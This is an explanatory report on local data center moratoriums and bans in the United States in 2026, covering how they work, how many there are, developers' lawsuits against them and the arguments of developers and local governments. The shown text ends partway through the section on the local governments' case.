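# Data center developers' lawsuits against local bans and moratoriums in the United States, 2026

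## What data center moratoriums are and why they spread

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on new data centers. Governments usually adopt one to gain time to write rules. Some moratoriums stop officials from accepting or approving applications, and others stop construction. A ban has no end date. By autumn 2026, several hundred towns, cities and counties in the United States had adopted moratoriums or, less often, bans. Developers began suing some of these governments that spring, and the courts must now decide how far a local government may go to keep data centers out.

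### Data centers and their neighbors

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, defines data centers as large facilities that hold the servers, storage systems and other equipment behind computers and networks. *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a Bipartisan Policy Center report, traces them back to server closets in offices and universities. In most areas, the purpose-built facilities that replaced those closets put little strain on local resources and rarely drew attention. Cloud computing, and then AI, increased the scale of data centers.

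The industry calls the largest facilities hyperscale. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) applies the word to campuses of 100 megawatts or more on several hundred acres. A single building may cover 250,000 square feet and draw 50 to 100 megawatts. That is 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to 50 times as much per square foot as a typical commercial building. Cooling equipment and backup generators produce 75 to 85 decibels of noise outside, and a finished campus may employ only 50 to 150 people. Bommarito cites no source for the figures on size, power and noise, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Some proposed projects would use far more power. In Saline Township, Michigan, the utility DTE Electric won approval for a contract to supply one project with 1,383 megawatts.

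Cooling can also take a lot of water. The International Energy Agency estimates that a 100-megawatt data center could consume about 530,000 gallons a day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. When DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025, its commissioners cited water demand, diesel fumes from generators, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electric rates. These concerns all arose from one campus proposed on about 95 acres.

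### How local governments control land

U.S. states regulate land use under the police power, a general power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare, and delegate part of it to local governments by statute. Most zoning statutes are based on a model act that the federal Commerce Department published in the 1920s. The Supreme Court upheld zoning as a valid use of the police power in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926).

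States differ in how much power they give local governments. About 31 apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers the state expressly grants, those necessarily implied by that grant, and those essential to the local government's purposes. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state forbids it. Many states mix the two. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule, while townships have only the powers the legislature gives them.

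Local governments typically control land use through a zoning code, which divides a territory into districts and lists the uses each one permits. Cities usually have a zoning code, but some counties, which govern the unincorporated areas outside city limits, do not. Texas counties generally lack zoning authority, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

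Where a code does exist, it may allow a use by right. Staff then approve any plan that meets the written standards, without a public hearing or a vote of elected officials. Alternatively, the code may require a specific use permit, which a council grants or refuses case by case after a hearing. (Some places call it a special use permit or a conditional use.)

Many zoning codes predate the data center boom and have no category for these buildings. Aurora, Illinois, had such a code and for years treated data centers as warehouses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). City staff therefore approved new ones by right, without a hearing at which residents could object.

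A city in Aurora's position can rewrite its code, but this takes time. Loudoun County, Virginia, which Bommarito calls the largest data center market in the world, needed more than a year to end by-right approval and require a special exception instead. It chose this route because it had concluded that Virginia law did not let it impose a moratorium. Other counties in Virginia, North Carolina and Michigan have made similar changes, which add site assessments, noise studies and public hearings, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*. Without a moratorium, the old rules still apply during the rewrite, so a developer who sees the change coming can hurry to file under them.

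### What a moratorium contains

Bommarito's working paper, current to April 2026, lists 222 measures from 30 states, some of them only proposed. About 207 cover data centers, and others cover solar farms, wind turbines, battery storage or cryptocurrency mines. The percentages below come from a larger, overlapping set of 348 texts, so they also include pauses on energy projects. Bommarito used AI tools to research and draft the paper, and a few of its figures differ between chapters.

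A city council, county board or township board can adopt a moratorium as either an interim zoning ordinance or a police power ordinance. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes a use from those permitted in a district, and it must follow the same steps as any zoning amendment, including planning commission review and a public hearing. A police power ordinance halts an activity, such as building data centers, and usually requires fewer steps. However, a court may strike it down if it finds that the ordinance really regulates land use and should have followed the zoning procedure.

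A moratorium's text normally opens with findings, the reasons for the pause. About a third of the texts include a finding that the existing code does not define or adequately regulate the use. New Orleans, for instance, found that data centers fit no classification in its zoning ordinance. Roughly half of the texts cite environmental effects, and about as many cite the electric grid. Water appears in 42.5% and noise in 26.4%. Nearly 65% include a promise to study the matter. A quarter contain no findings, and 58.9% do not define the use they halt, which leaves officials and developers to argue over whether a given building counts.

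Moratoriums also vary in which approvals they suspend. Most commonly, in 22.1% of the texts, they suspend every approval for data centers. Others suspend building permits (20.7%), site plan approvals (11.5%), special use permits (11.2%) or rezonings (8.6%). DeKalb County barred staff from accepting new applications and, in a separate clause, from granting or denying permits, which covered applications already on file. Most moratoriums apply throughout the jurisdiction, but about one in eight covers only unincorporated areas, because a county cannot bind the cities inside it.

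Moratoriums typically last a year. Among the 154 texts that give a length in days, the median is 365, and the middle half run from 182 to 365. Some end on a set date and others after a set period. The one in Chatham County, North Carolina, ends on February 11, 2027, or when new zoning rules are approved, whichever comes first. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a new zoning district for technology. No end is stated in 7.8% of the texts, which makes them hard to tell from a ban.

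Local governments can also extend a short moratorium. DeKalb County has extended its original 100-day moratorium several times. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on November 9, 2026, to keep its moratorium until June 30, 2027. Until then, the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications that would let anyone build, expand or operate a data center.

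Only 22.7% of the texts exempt anything. Exemptions matter for the lawsuits because developers who have already bought land or obtained an approval have the most to lose from a pause. Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted existing projects when it adopted its 150-day moratorium in June 2026. Montgomery County, Maryland's 18-month moratorium applies only to projects that have not yet received a building permit, according to S&P Global (2026). The county defines a large data center as a facility, or group of facilities, with a combined monthly electricity demand of at least 25 megawatts. Council members said the 18 months would leave time for state and county studies before they considered permanent zoning rules.

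### Why they spread

Moratoriums on data centers were rare before 2025. Of the dated measures in Bommarito's inventory, 59 are from 2025 and 130 are from the first four months of 2026. He links the surge mainly to investment in AI, which brought hyperscale proposals to places that had never dealt with a data center. Many local codes had no rules specific to data centers, and a moratorium gave officials time to write them. Public hostility also helped moratoriums spread. Greenwood reported that voters had favored tighter controls in 46 of 47 local ballot measures by November 4.

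Moratoriums tend to follow proposals for particular projects. Troup County, Georgia, adopted a 90-day moratorium after a proposal for a $9.7 billion campus that would need nearly 600 megawatts. In Michigan, Pittsfield Township and Howell Township adopted moratoriums in November 2025, and by April about 34 communities in the state had joined them. Howell Township adopted its six-month pause after a proposal for a $1 billion campus on more than 1,000 acres, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. Elsewhere, developers have agreed to wider setbacks, noise limits or payments for infrastructure in exchange for approval once a pause ended. A moratorium can therefore also give a local government leverage over developers, whatever its stated purpose.

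State law also affects where moratoriums appear. Bommarito found many in Ohio, Michigan and Georgia, which give at least some local governments broad authority, and none in Virginia. Most moratoriums are in metropolitan areas, as Tilton (2026) reported in September in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, even though more of the new facilities are going to rural areas. That month, Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some governments had begun to adopt restrictions before any developer had proposed a project.

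### How many there are

Totals published in the summer of 2026 range from 54 to more than 530. Much of the spread comes from what each one counts.

In May, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* put the number of jurisdictions with bans at 69 in its headline. Its figures came from the US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, which had grown from eight entries to 78 in a year. Of these, 50 were active temporary measures and four were permanent bans. The rest included proposed and expired measures, and others that officials were still drafting or exploring. The article does not explain which entries make up the 69.

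The Bipartisan Policy Center's July 29 report gives a figure of 54, which covers only enacted local moratoriums. Tyndall and colleagues give no method or cut-off date. The figure was probably out of date when the report appeared, since the tracker already listed about as many in force in May.

More than 100 local governments had enacted "outright bans or restrictions" by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises developers. That category is broader than bans and moratoriums, because a restriction may not stop a project, and the firm publishes no list. According to the alert, these measures blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects, but Bommarito cites the same figure as an estimate from early 2025, before most of the measures existed.

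The August tracker from the National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, listed 76 localities that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Most had succeeded, but only three had enacted permanent bans. The list was far from complete. Researchers at Georgia Tech had found almost 40 local moratoriums in Georgia alone.

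Broader searches gave much larger numbers. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported at the end of June that local governments had adopted over 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority in 2026. In August the news site Heatmap counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them passed since June 1. The Information, another news site, counted more than 500 jurisdictions. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* reports both totals but cautions that many such measures are setback, noise or water rules that a developer can design around.

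The autumn tallies still disagree. On October 7, Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or ban. Ten days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted just over 300 local moratoriums. Permanent bans are probably too few to explain the gap, so the difference must come from how each source defined a moratorium or how thoroughly it searched. The published tallies only narrow the number to between 300 and 500.

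SemiAnalysis also checked each planned project, as Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts of data centers in areas with a moratorium. The firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, because most of the moratoriums did not cover the project's site, did not affect the permit it still needed, or would end too soon to delay it.

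## The lawsuits filed in 2026

Developers began suing over local bans and moratoriums in late March 2026. By mid-November they had sued at least ten local governments in eight states. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless*, a survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter dated August 14, 2026, found that no suit against a moratorium had yet reached a decision on the merits, although some had led to a repeal or a settlement.

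### From March to November

ExoticRidge, a cryptocurrency-mining company, filed the earliest of the ten suits on March 31, against Hawkins County, Tennessee. It challenges what the Beacon Center of Tennessee, which supports the suit, calls an arbitrary data center ban. In April, ECO TIP West sued Chatham County, North Carolina. RCM Hill filed its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) against Hill County, Texas, on May 27. The county had repealed its moratorium by June 5, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

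Legal challenges became more frequent in July. Hexa Builders demanded $300 million from Monroe Township, New Jersey, which had banned data centers and found the company's application to build one incomplete, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In Kentucky, a developer filed two suits against Cave City, which had adopted a moratorium days after receiving the developer's plans, according to *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, a blog post by the law firm Napoli Shkolnik.

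Three more suits became public within two weeks in August. On August 10, WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026) reported a suit against DeKalb County, Georgia. DC Blox, a data center company, sued Nashville's metropolitan government on August 11, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). By August 20, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty had sued Gibraltar, Michigan, according to Petrus's *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* (2026). Arnold & Porter's survey also lists a suit by Thor Equities and others against Urbana, Ohio.

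The most recent suit challenges a ban that voters adopted. According to Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, the real estate developer Prologis sued Trenton, Ohio, on November 12, just after about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment banning data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Voters elsewhere approved similar measures the same day as Trenton's, and Giella notes that some of the new restrictions could conflict with approvals that developers already hold. Similar suits may therefore follow.

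The table lists the ten suits. *Ultra vires* means beyond the legal powers of the body that acted. A vested right allows a developer to complete a project under the rules in force when the developer reached a stage specified by state law. A taking is a government action that burdens property so heavily that the Constitution requires compensation. A date marked "by" in the first column is the date of a report on the suit, so the developer may have filed earlier.

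| Filed (2026) | Plaintiff | Defendant | Court | Measure attacked | Main claims | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | ExoticRidge | Hawkins County, Tennessee | Unconfirmed | Ban covering cryptocurrency mining | Due process; equal protection | Pending in August |
| April | ECO TIP West | Chatham County, North Carolina | State (Chatham County Superior Court) | 12-month moratorium | Ultra vires; defective procedure | No merits ruling by August 14 |
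| May 27 | RCM Hill | Hill County, Texas | Federal (Western District of Texas) | Moratorium on starting construction | Ultra vires; taking | County repealed the moratorium; case over |
| By July 17 | Hexa Builders | Monroe Township, New Jersey | Unconfirmed | Ban | Financial losses of $300 million | Pending in July |
| July | An industrial developer (two suits) | Cave City, Kentucky | Unconfirmed | One-year moratorium | Invalid moratorium; invalid annexation of the site | Pending in the summer |
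| By August 10 | A company that owns land in the county | DeKalb County, Georgia | Unconfirmed | Moratorium | Broken assurances; seeks $30 million | Pending in August |
| August 11 | DC Blox | Metro Nashville, Tennessee | Federal (Nashville) | Moratorium to December 1; new zoning rules | Equal protection; vested right | Judge dismissed the suit in October, with leave to refile some claims; new hearing set for December 1 |
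| By August 14 | Thor Equities and others | Urbana, Ohio | Federal (Southern District of Ohio) | Moratorium | Ultra vires; defective procedure | No merits ruling by August 14 |
| By August 20 | Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty | Gibraltar, Michigan | Federal | One-year moratorium | Unlawful halt to a pending application | Pending in August |
| November 12 | Prologis | Trenton, Ohio | Federal | Voter-approved ban above 25 megawatts | Vested right; unconstitutional ban | Pending in November |

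The latest status for seven of the ten suits dates from the summer, so courts may have ruled since. The list is probably incomplete, because the national and trade press can easily miss a suit in a small county.

### The August press reports

In August, Bloomberg Law reported that developers had begun suing local governments. According to Tom's Hardware's August 12 article on the report, *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*, some developers alleged that officials had exceeded their authority, and others alleged violations of due process and equal protection. John Crossley, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Bloomberg Law that blanket refusals would become a problem, especially in places that need data centers.

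The article's examples, from Hill County and Hawkins County, were older suits. RCM Hill had sued eleven weeks earlier, and its case was already over. ExoticRidge had sued more than four months earlier, and it mines cryptocurrency, so the headline's "AI data center developers" does not describe it well. On July 29, the trade press article *Amid US community pushback on data centers, developers fight back in court* (Miller, 2026) had already described a growing wave of lawsuits. Still, the August reports reflected a real increase, since the DeKalb County and Nashville suits became public in the same week.

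### Suits over single projects and suits by residents

The Tom's Hardware article grouped suits against bans and moratoriums with suits over rejected applications, but developers seek different things from the court in each. A developer who challenges a moratorium contests a rule that binds every developer in the area, and a win can remove the rule for all of them. The local government can also end such a case early by repealing the rule.

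A developer can win a suit over a single project without overturning the local rules. The developer asks the court to approve the project, order officials to reconsider it, or award money. In Hood County, Texas, developers argued that their concept plan for two data centers had won approval automatically. A state judge dismissed the suit in July, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing has sued the city of Imperial, California, in federal court, alleging, among other things, that officials retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. The suit's low docket number suggests that it was filed in January, before any of the suits in the table.

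Some suits seek two remedies. DC Blox, for example, asked the court to strike down Nashville's moratorium and to order the Metro government to resume work on the company's permits.

Residents sue for the opposite purpose, asking courts to cancel approvals that local governments have granted. Arnold & Porter found that suits by data center opponents against local zoning decisions were the most common. *County Board defends data center approval in court* (Raju, 2026) reports that several people living about a mile or less from a planned hyperscale data center in Sangamon County, Illinois, sued over the county board's approval of it. Such a suit can delay a project even before a ruling. In Statesboro, Georgia, the city attorney said that a suit against a rezoning had frozen action on the developers' special permit, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Action on data center special permit frozen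 by lawsuit, says city attorney*.

Opponents of data centers have also won on the merits. A Virginia court threw out three data center rezonings because the county had advertised the proposed ordinances before the public could inspect them. Developers make similar arguments about notice and hearings when they challenge moratoriums. A local government that fails to follow required procedures can therefore lose to opponents if it approved data centers, or to developers if it paused them.

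### Why some developers choose federal court and others state court

At least five of the ten suits in the table are in federal court, and at least one is in state court. Developers choose the court largely based on which of their claims they consider strongest.

Federal courts mainly hear claims under federal law. A developer can get into one by alleging that a moratorium denied it due process or equal protection, or took its property without compensation. The usual basis for such a claim is Section 1983, the federal statute under which people sue local governments for violating federal rights. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal suits from across the country in which developers say that moratoriums expressly target their projects. (A developer from another state can sometimes sue in federal court on state-law claims alone.)

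A federal court hearing a federal claim can usually decide related state-law claims too. RCM Hill's suit combined both kinds of claim in what K&L Gates (2026) calls a multipronged constitutional and state-law challenge. The developer can then argue in a single case that the county had no power to adopt the moratorium and that, even if it did, the Constitution requires the county to pay compensation.

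Section 1983 also allows damages, and a plaintiff who wins can usually recover attorney's fees. But state courts hear Section 1983 claims too, so money alone does not explain a preference for federal court. Many states, including Ohio and Texas, elect their trial judges, so a developer fighting a ban that most local voters support may prefer a federal judge, who holds office for life.

Until the Supreme Court decided *Knick v. Township of Scott* in 2019, a property owner with a takings claim against a local government generally had to seek compensation in state court before suing in federal court. A federal court can still dismiss a land-use claim as unripe, meaning premature, if the government has not yet made a final decision on what the owner may build. Local governments can use this rule to defend moratoriums, because a moratorium postpones that decision.

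The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, has weakened that defense. It held that a developer's takings and due process claims over a stalled Nashville building permit were ripe, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The city had put the application on indefinite hold, and Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the developer, says the freeze lasted four years. Six of the ten suits in the table come from the Sixth Circuit's states, but most of the moratoriums they challenge last a year or less, so local governments can argue that a ruling about an indefinite hold does not apply to them.

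A ripe claim can still fail. The judge who dismissed DC Blox's suit found it unclear which rights the company believed Metro had taken away, according to *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026).

Developers whose best arguments rest on state law are better off in state court. ECO TIP West's suit in Chatham County, for example, depends on the county's powers and the steps it had to follow. In Andover Township, New Jersey, a developer has also asked a state court to overturn a ban that blocks its project on a former airport site. A state's courts have the final say on what its statutes mean, while a federal judge must predict how the state's highest court would read them. A federal judge who rejects the constitutional claims will also often decline to decide the state-law claims, which the developer must then bring again in state court.

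Developers who want to stay in state court have a reason to leave federal claims out of their complaints. If a complaint includes one, the local government can usually move the case to federal court.

A dispute sometimes ends up in both federal and state court. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* reported that a federal judge would hear arguments on DC Blox's dismissed suit on December 1. On December 3, Nashville's zoning appeals board ruled that the company had no vested right to build under the old rules. DC Blox can appeal that ruling to Davidson County Chancery Court, a state court, according to the same site's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*.

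## The developers' case

Developers, their lawyers and their allies argue that bans and moratoriums are unfair and bad policy, as well as unlawful. They say companies relied on the old rules, officials are singling out one industry, and even a short pause can end a project. They also say the country needs the data center capacity and host communities benefit from the tax revenue.

### Reliance on the old rules

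Developers spend heavily before a data center earns anything, and they decide what to spend based on the zoning code and what officials say it allows. They argue that a government should not tell them a project is allowed and then reverse itself after they have spent the money.

Prologis has perhaps the clearest example. In 2025, Trenton, Ohio, amended its zoning to allow data centers in the relevant industrial district, and that December it issued a zoning certificate for the company's 250-megawatt project. A resident appealed the site plan approval in April 2026. Prologis says the city kept issuing permits until the appeal failed in June. Giella reports that the company says it has invested more than $42 million in the project, which is ten times the size that voters agreed to allow in November.

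The city council in Urbana, Ohio, approved a tax abatement for Thor Equities in November 2025, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). The zoning board rejected the company's site plan early the next year, the council adopted a 12-month moratorium in March, and in June it repealed the ordinance that had allowed data centers. In Chatham County, North Carolina, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on land that state and local officials had promoted for large manufacturing and technology projects. It also says it had county approvals before the county's moratorium, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

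Hawkins County, Tennessee, has no zoning code. In 2023 its commissioners voted never to adopt the County Powers Act, a state law that lets counties without zoning regulate land use. They did not know that the county had adopted it in 2012. Beacon Center's *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County* (2026) says that ExoticRidge relied on the commissioners' word and the county's website, and then got ten minutes' notice of the resolution that banned data centers.

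These accounts come mostly from the plaintiffs, and residents may never have agreed to the approvals that developers relied on. Lorie Blankenship, who runs a group opposing the Trenton project, argues that residents should have vetted and approved it. The timing of moratoriums also weakens the developers' argument. Brian Connolly, a real estate researcher at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that a local government will naturally not adopt a moratorium until a new land use threatens to arrive. Some developer will nearly always have plans under way by then, so if plans alone could block a rule change, few governments could pause development in time.

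How much a developer can fairly claim depends on how far its project had progressed. Prologis had permits and had started building. Raeden has less to lose because its contract to buy the Gibraltar, Michigan, site depends on approval of the data center. Even a strong claim of reliance supports exempting only that project, not keeping the old code for everyone else. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, took this approach in November, when its planning commission approved a data center under the old ordinance because the developers had applied before the city changed its rules in October.

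### One industry singled out

The Beacon Center favors letting owners build data centers on their land as long as they do not interfere with other people's rights. A blanket ban applies whether or not a facility harms anyone. ExoticRidge planned to generate its own electricity from ethane that a gas-processing plant on the site now burns off. The project would have taken no power from the grid and would have extinguished a flame that the company calls an eyesore. Hawkins County banned the project anyway, while leaving other industries free to operate.

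Builders' groups make the same complaint about statewide pauses. Koutroubas (2026), writing for the Associated General Contractors of New Hampshire, objected that the state's proposed one-year moratorium meant "halting an entire category of commercial development."

In Gibraltar, Raeden and Cal Realty want to reuse a building on the former McLouth Steel property, now a steel-processing site. The polluted land next door is in the federal Superfund cleanup program. The companies say their data center would affect the city far less than past industry did, because it would generate most of its own power and recirculate its cooling water. DC Blox also points to the past use of the property in Nashville, where the technology company Asurion had offices and a data center. DC Blox's complaint cites public comments by the mayor and a council member as evidence that Metro wanted to stop this project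 in particular, according to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*.

Evidence from Virginia supports the developers on water. The state's legislative auditors found that about 83% of data centers there use no more water than an average large office building, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from GMU CARE at George Mason University. A Virginia county that allowed offices but banned data centers over water use would struggle to justify treating them differently.

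Data centers do differ from most other businesses in how much electricity they use. Planet Detroit reports that a 100-megawatt facility uses as much power as about 80,000 households. Few other businesses would bring that much demand to a city the size of Gibraltar, which has just under 5,000 residents. But this is a reason to regulate all large power users, whatever they do with the power. Virginia's utility regulators did so in November 2025, when they created a separate rate class for customers of 25 megawatts or more. Those customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they do not use it. Trenton's limit is also 25 megawatts, but it applies only to data centers.

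### Why a pause can end a project

Developers often secure land with an option or a conditional contract, which lapses if they do not close the purchase in time. They also apply for a grid connection, and may have to pay deposits or prove that they control the site to keep their place in the queue. A developer whose land contract expires during a moratorium can therefore lose the power connection too. It would then have to start over elsewhere, though another developer might later build on the same land.

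RCM Hill said that Hill County's moratorium had destroyed the value of the company's rights to buy 800 acres, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). RCM Hill's complaint also cited grid deadlines. Extensions add to the risk because a company that could survive DeKalb County's original 100-day moratorium may not survive several renewals, and it cannot know how many there will be.

Business groups say that moratoriums do damage beyond the projects they put on hold. The Niagara USA Chamber (2026) called a proposed statewide moratorium in New York "an economic stop sign" and warned that developers can easily move their projects elsewhere and will not wait. Robert Montejo, a Duane Morris lawyer who represents developers, told Modrich (2026) that broad moratoriums create uncertainty, which can lead developers and investors to choose places with more predictable rules.

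There is little independent evidence that pauses kill many projects. SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums to delay only three. Its count does not show whether those three could survive the delay, so the harm may be severe but rare. Developers can also partly protect themselves. K&L Gates advises companies to tailor their force majeure clauses to the risk of new regulation. These clauses excuse a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. The advice is more useful to developers negotiating land contracts now than to those that signed before moratoriums became common.

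### National need and local revenue

John Crossley warned about blanket refusals by people who say "we're never approving data centers anymore," Tom's Hardware reported. Worldwide spending on data centers could reach $7 trillion by 2030, according to Arnold & Porter, and the Trump administration has told federal agencies to speed up permits. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said that building data centers is "too important" to stop.

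A data center's noise and power lines affect the town around it, while most of its users live elsewhere. Each town may therefore have good reason to refuse one, even if the country would suffer if every town did. But a national shortage would not show that any particular town should host a data center. Segal and Montejo also both expect the industry to build its data centers regardless, in which case local bans would mostly change where it builds them.

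The industry sometimes favors local control. The Data Center Coalition (2026), its national trade association, opposed a statewide moratorium in Maryland partly because the measure would stop local authorities from pursuing the jobs and investment they wanted. Towns that ban data centers also claim the right to choose their own economic strategy.

For host communities, the strongest argument is tax revenue, and the best figures come from Northern Virginia. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) put tax revenue from data centers at $293.7 million for 2024, up 77% in a year. About half came from taxes on business property, mainly computer equipment, and nearly all the rest from taxes on real estate. In neighboring Loudoun County, data centers generate 38% of general fund revenue, the county administrator said in Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget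 for FY 2026*. He said that money let the county raise spending while proposing its largest tax rate cuts in at least a decade. The county has since planned to use "excess" data center taxes instead of new debt to fund roads, schools and other projects, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026).

The state government benefits less, because Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax. In fiscal 2025, companies in the program reported investing $48.6 billion and adding 1,610 jobs, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They saved $1.9 billion in tax, or about $1.2 million per added job, though much of the exempt equipment may have gone to existing sites.

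The department estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in exemptions. Local governments would collect about two-thirds of the $5.3 billion. State revenue alone would cover only about half the cost of the exemption, close to the 48 cents on the dollar that GMU CARE cites from the legislative auditors. A county can therefore profit from a data center even if the state loses money on it. The companies supplied the data behind the estimate, and no state agency independently validated it.

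Local Progress, which advises local elected officials, counters in *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) that the promised economic benefits rarely materialize and that tax breaks drain public budgets. The revenue in Prince William and Loudoun counties is too large to fit that description. However, those counties belong to the world's largest cluster of data centers, so a county with a single campus should expect much less. A local tax abatement, like the one Urbana approved, would reduce the gain further.

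The industry's case on jobs is weaker. The Data Center Coalition cites a study by the accounting firm PwC that found 7,780 direct jobs in Maryland in 2023 and 40,560 in total. The coalition also says that each data center job supports six others, but the Maryland figures imply about four. Virginia's model gives a ratio of about 2.4. Such models start with the direct jobs, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by the spending of both groups of workers, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, so the total depends heavily on the multiplier used.

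*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state's legislative auditor, attributes 74,000 jobs a year in the state to the data center industry. According to GMU CARE, about 59,000 of these are temporary construction jobs, and a typical finished data center employs about 50 people.

Studies of what happened after data centers opened offer better evidence than multipliers do. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) cites research that found total private employment rose 3.5% to 5% over five to six years in counties that received their first large facility. The benefits were weak or negligible in rural counties, which seriously limits the argument in places like Hill County and Hawkins County.

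Some supporters add that data centers lower electricity prices, since a utility can spread its fixed costs over more sales. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling a state's data center capacity reduces residential prices by 3.5%. Its data cover facilities built from 2015 to 2024, when the grid was under less strain. Virginia's auditors projected that a typical household's costs would instead rise by $7 to $23 a month by 2030, depending on how fast the industry grows.

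### Suing, negotiating or moving

Developers disagree about what to do when a local government blocks data centers. The strongest argument for suing is Hill County's quick repeal of its blanket pause. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) said that the repeal appeared to validate the suit, but warned that the county's new approval process might still be onerous. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School said in Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) that such suits are "fairly cheap" to bring and costly for local governments to defend. Large demands for money add to the pressure on those governments. Hexa Builders filed a $300 million suit against Monroe Township in a New Jersey state court on June 5, and the case is now in federal court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data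 centers* (2026).

Other developers would rather persuade local governments than sue them. In Bethlehem, Boyle Construction said it would try to meet as many of the new zoning requirements as possible, even though they did not apply to its project. McGuireWoods urges developers to engage with officials and the public early, while they can still influence the rules. Some developers sign community benefits agreements, contracts in which they promise money or other help to their neighbors. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight of these agreements. A negotiated approval has a practical advantage over a court victory because a data center may need permits and services from the same local government for decades.

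In March, Raeden's chief operating officer, Jason Green, told Planet Detroit that he disliked litigation and that without community support "there's no reason for us to be here." The company sued the city of Gibraltar on August 17. A spokesperson said that the suit was about the review process and that Raeden still wanted to address residents' concerns. Connolly suspects that Raeden sued to get the city to negotiate, since Gibraltar could have to pay damages and attorneys' fees if it loses.

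Lawsuits have had that effect elsewhere in Michigan. Saline Township settled after a developer sued over a denied rezoning, and the data center is now under construction. Another developer sued Wixom in August, and the city has considered finishing its new rules and ending its moratorium early.

Developers can also leave, and the AI Now Institute warns in *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for opponents of data centers, that they may move their proposals to neighboring districts with weaker protections. Moving is easiest for a company that has not yet bought land or secured power. When business groups call projects highly mobile, they weaken the claim that a local pause threatens the nation's capacity, though a developer that moves still loses what it spent on the old site. Prologis, which already has a project under construction in Trenton, would have to abandon far more than a company that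 holds only an option.

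## The case for local governments and residents

Officials and residents who support moratoriums argue that a community needs time to write rules before a data center arrives, and that old zoning codes give the public no say. They also argue that neighbors bear the effects of its noise, water use and demands on the grid. Most of those neighbors will stay where they are, while a developer can look for another site. Supporters also say that lawsuits scare small governments out of acting.

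### Time to write rules

McMinnville, Tennessee, a city of about 14,000, adopted an 18-month moratorium on June 9, 2026, after a developer proposed a 25-megawatt data center near homes. The city administrator, Nolan Ming, wrote after the vote that a moratorium is "a responsible time-out," not a permanent ban, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Local Tennessee officials are putting data center plans on ice*. Ming said the city would study the grid, water, noise and health effects and update its zoning. Brian Connolly, the University of Michigan researcher, said in GPB's *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through Ga. counties* (2025) that governments usually adopt moratoriums because they are not ready for a land use that many of them have never dealt with.

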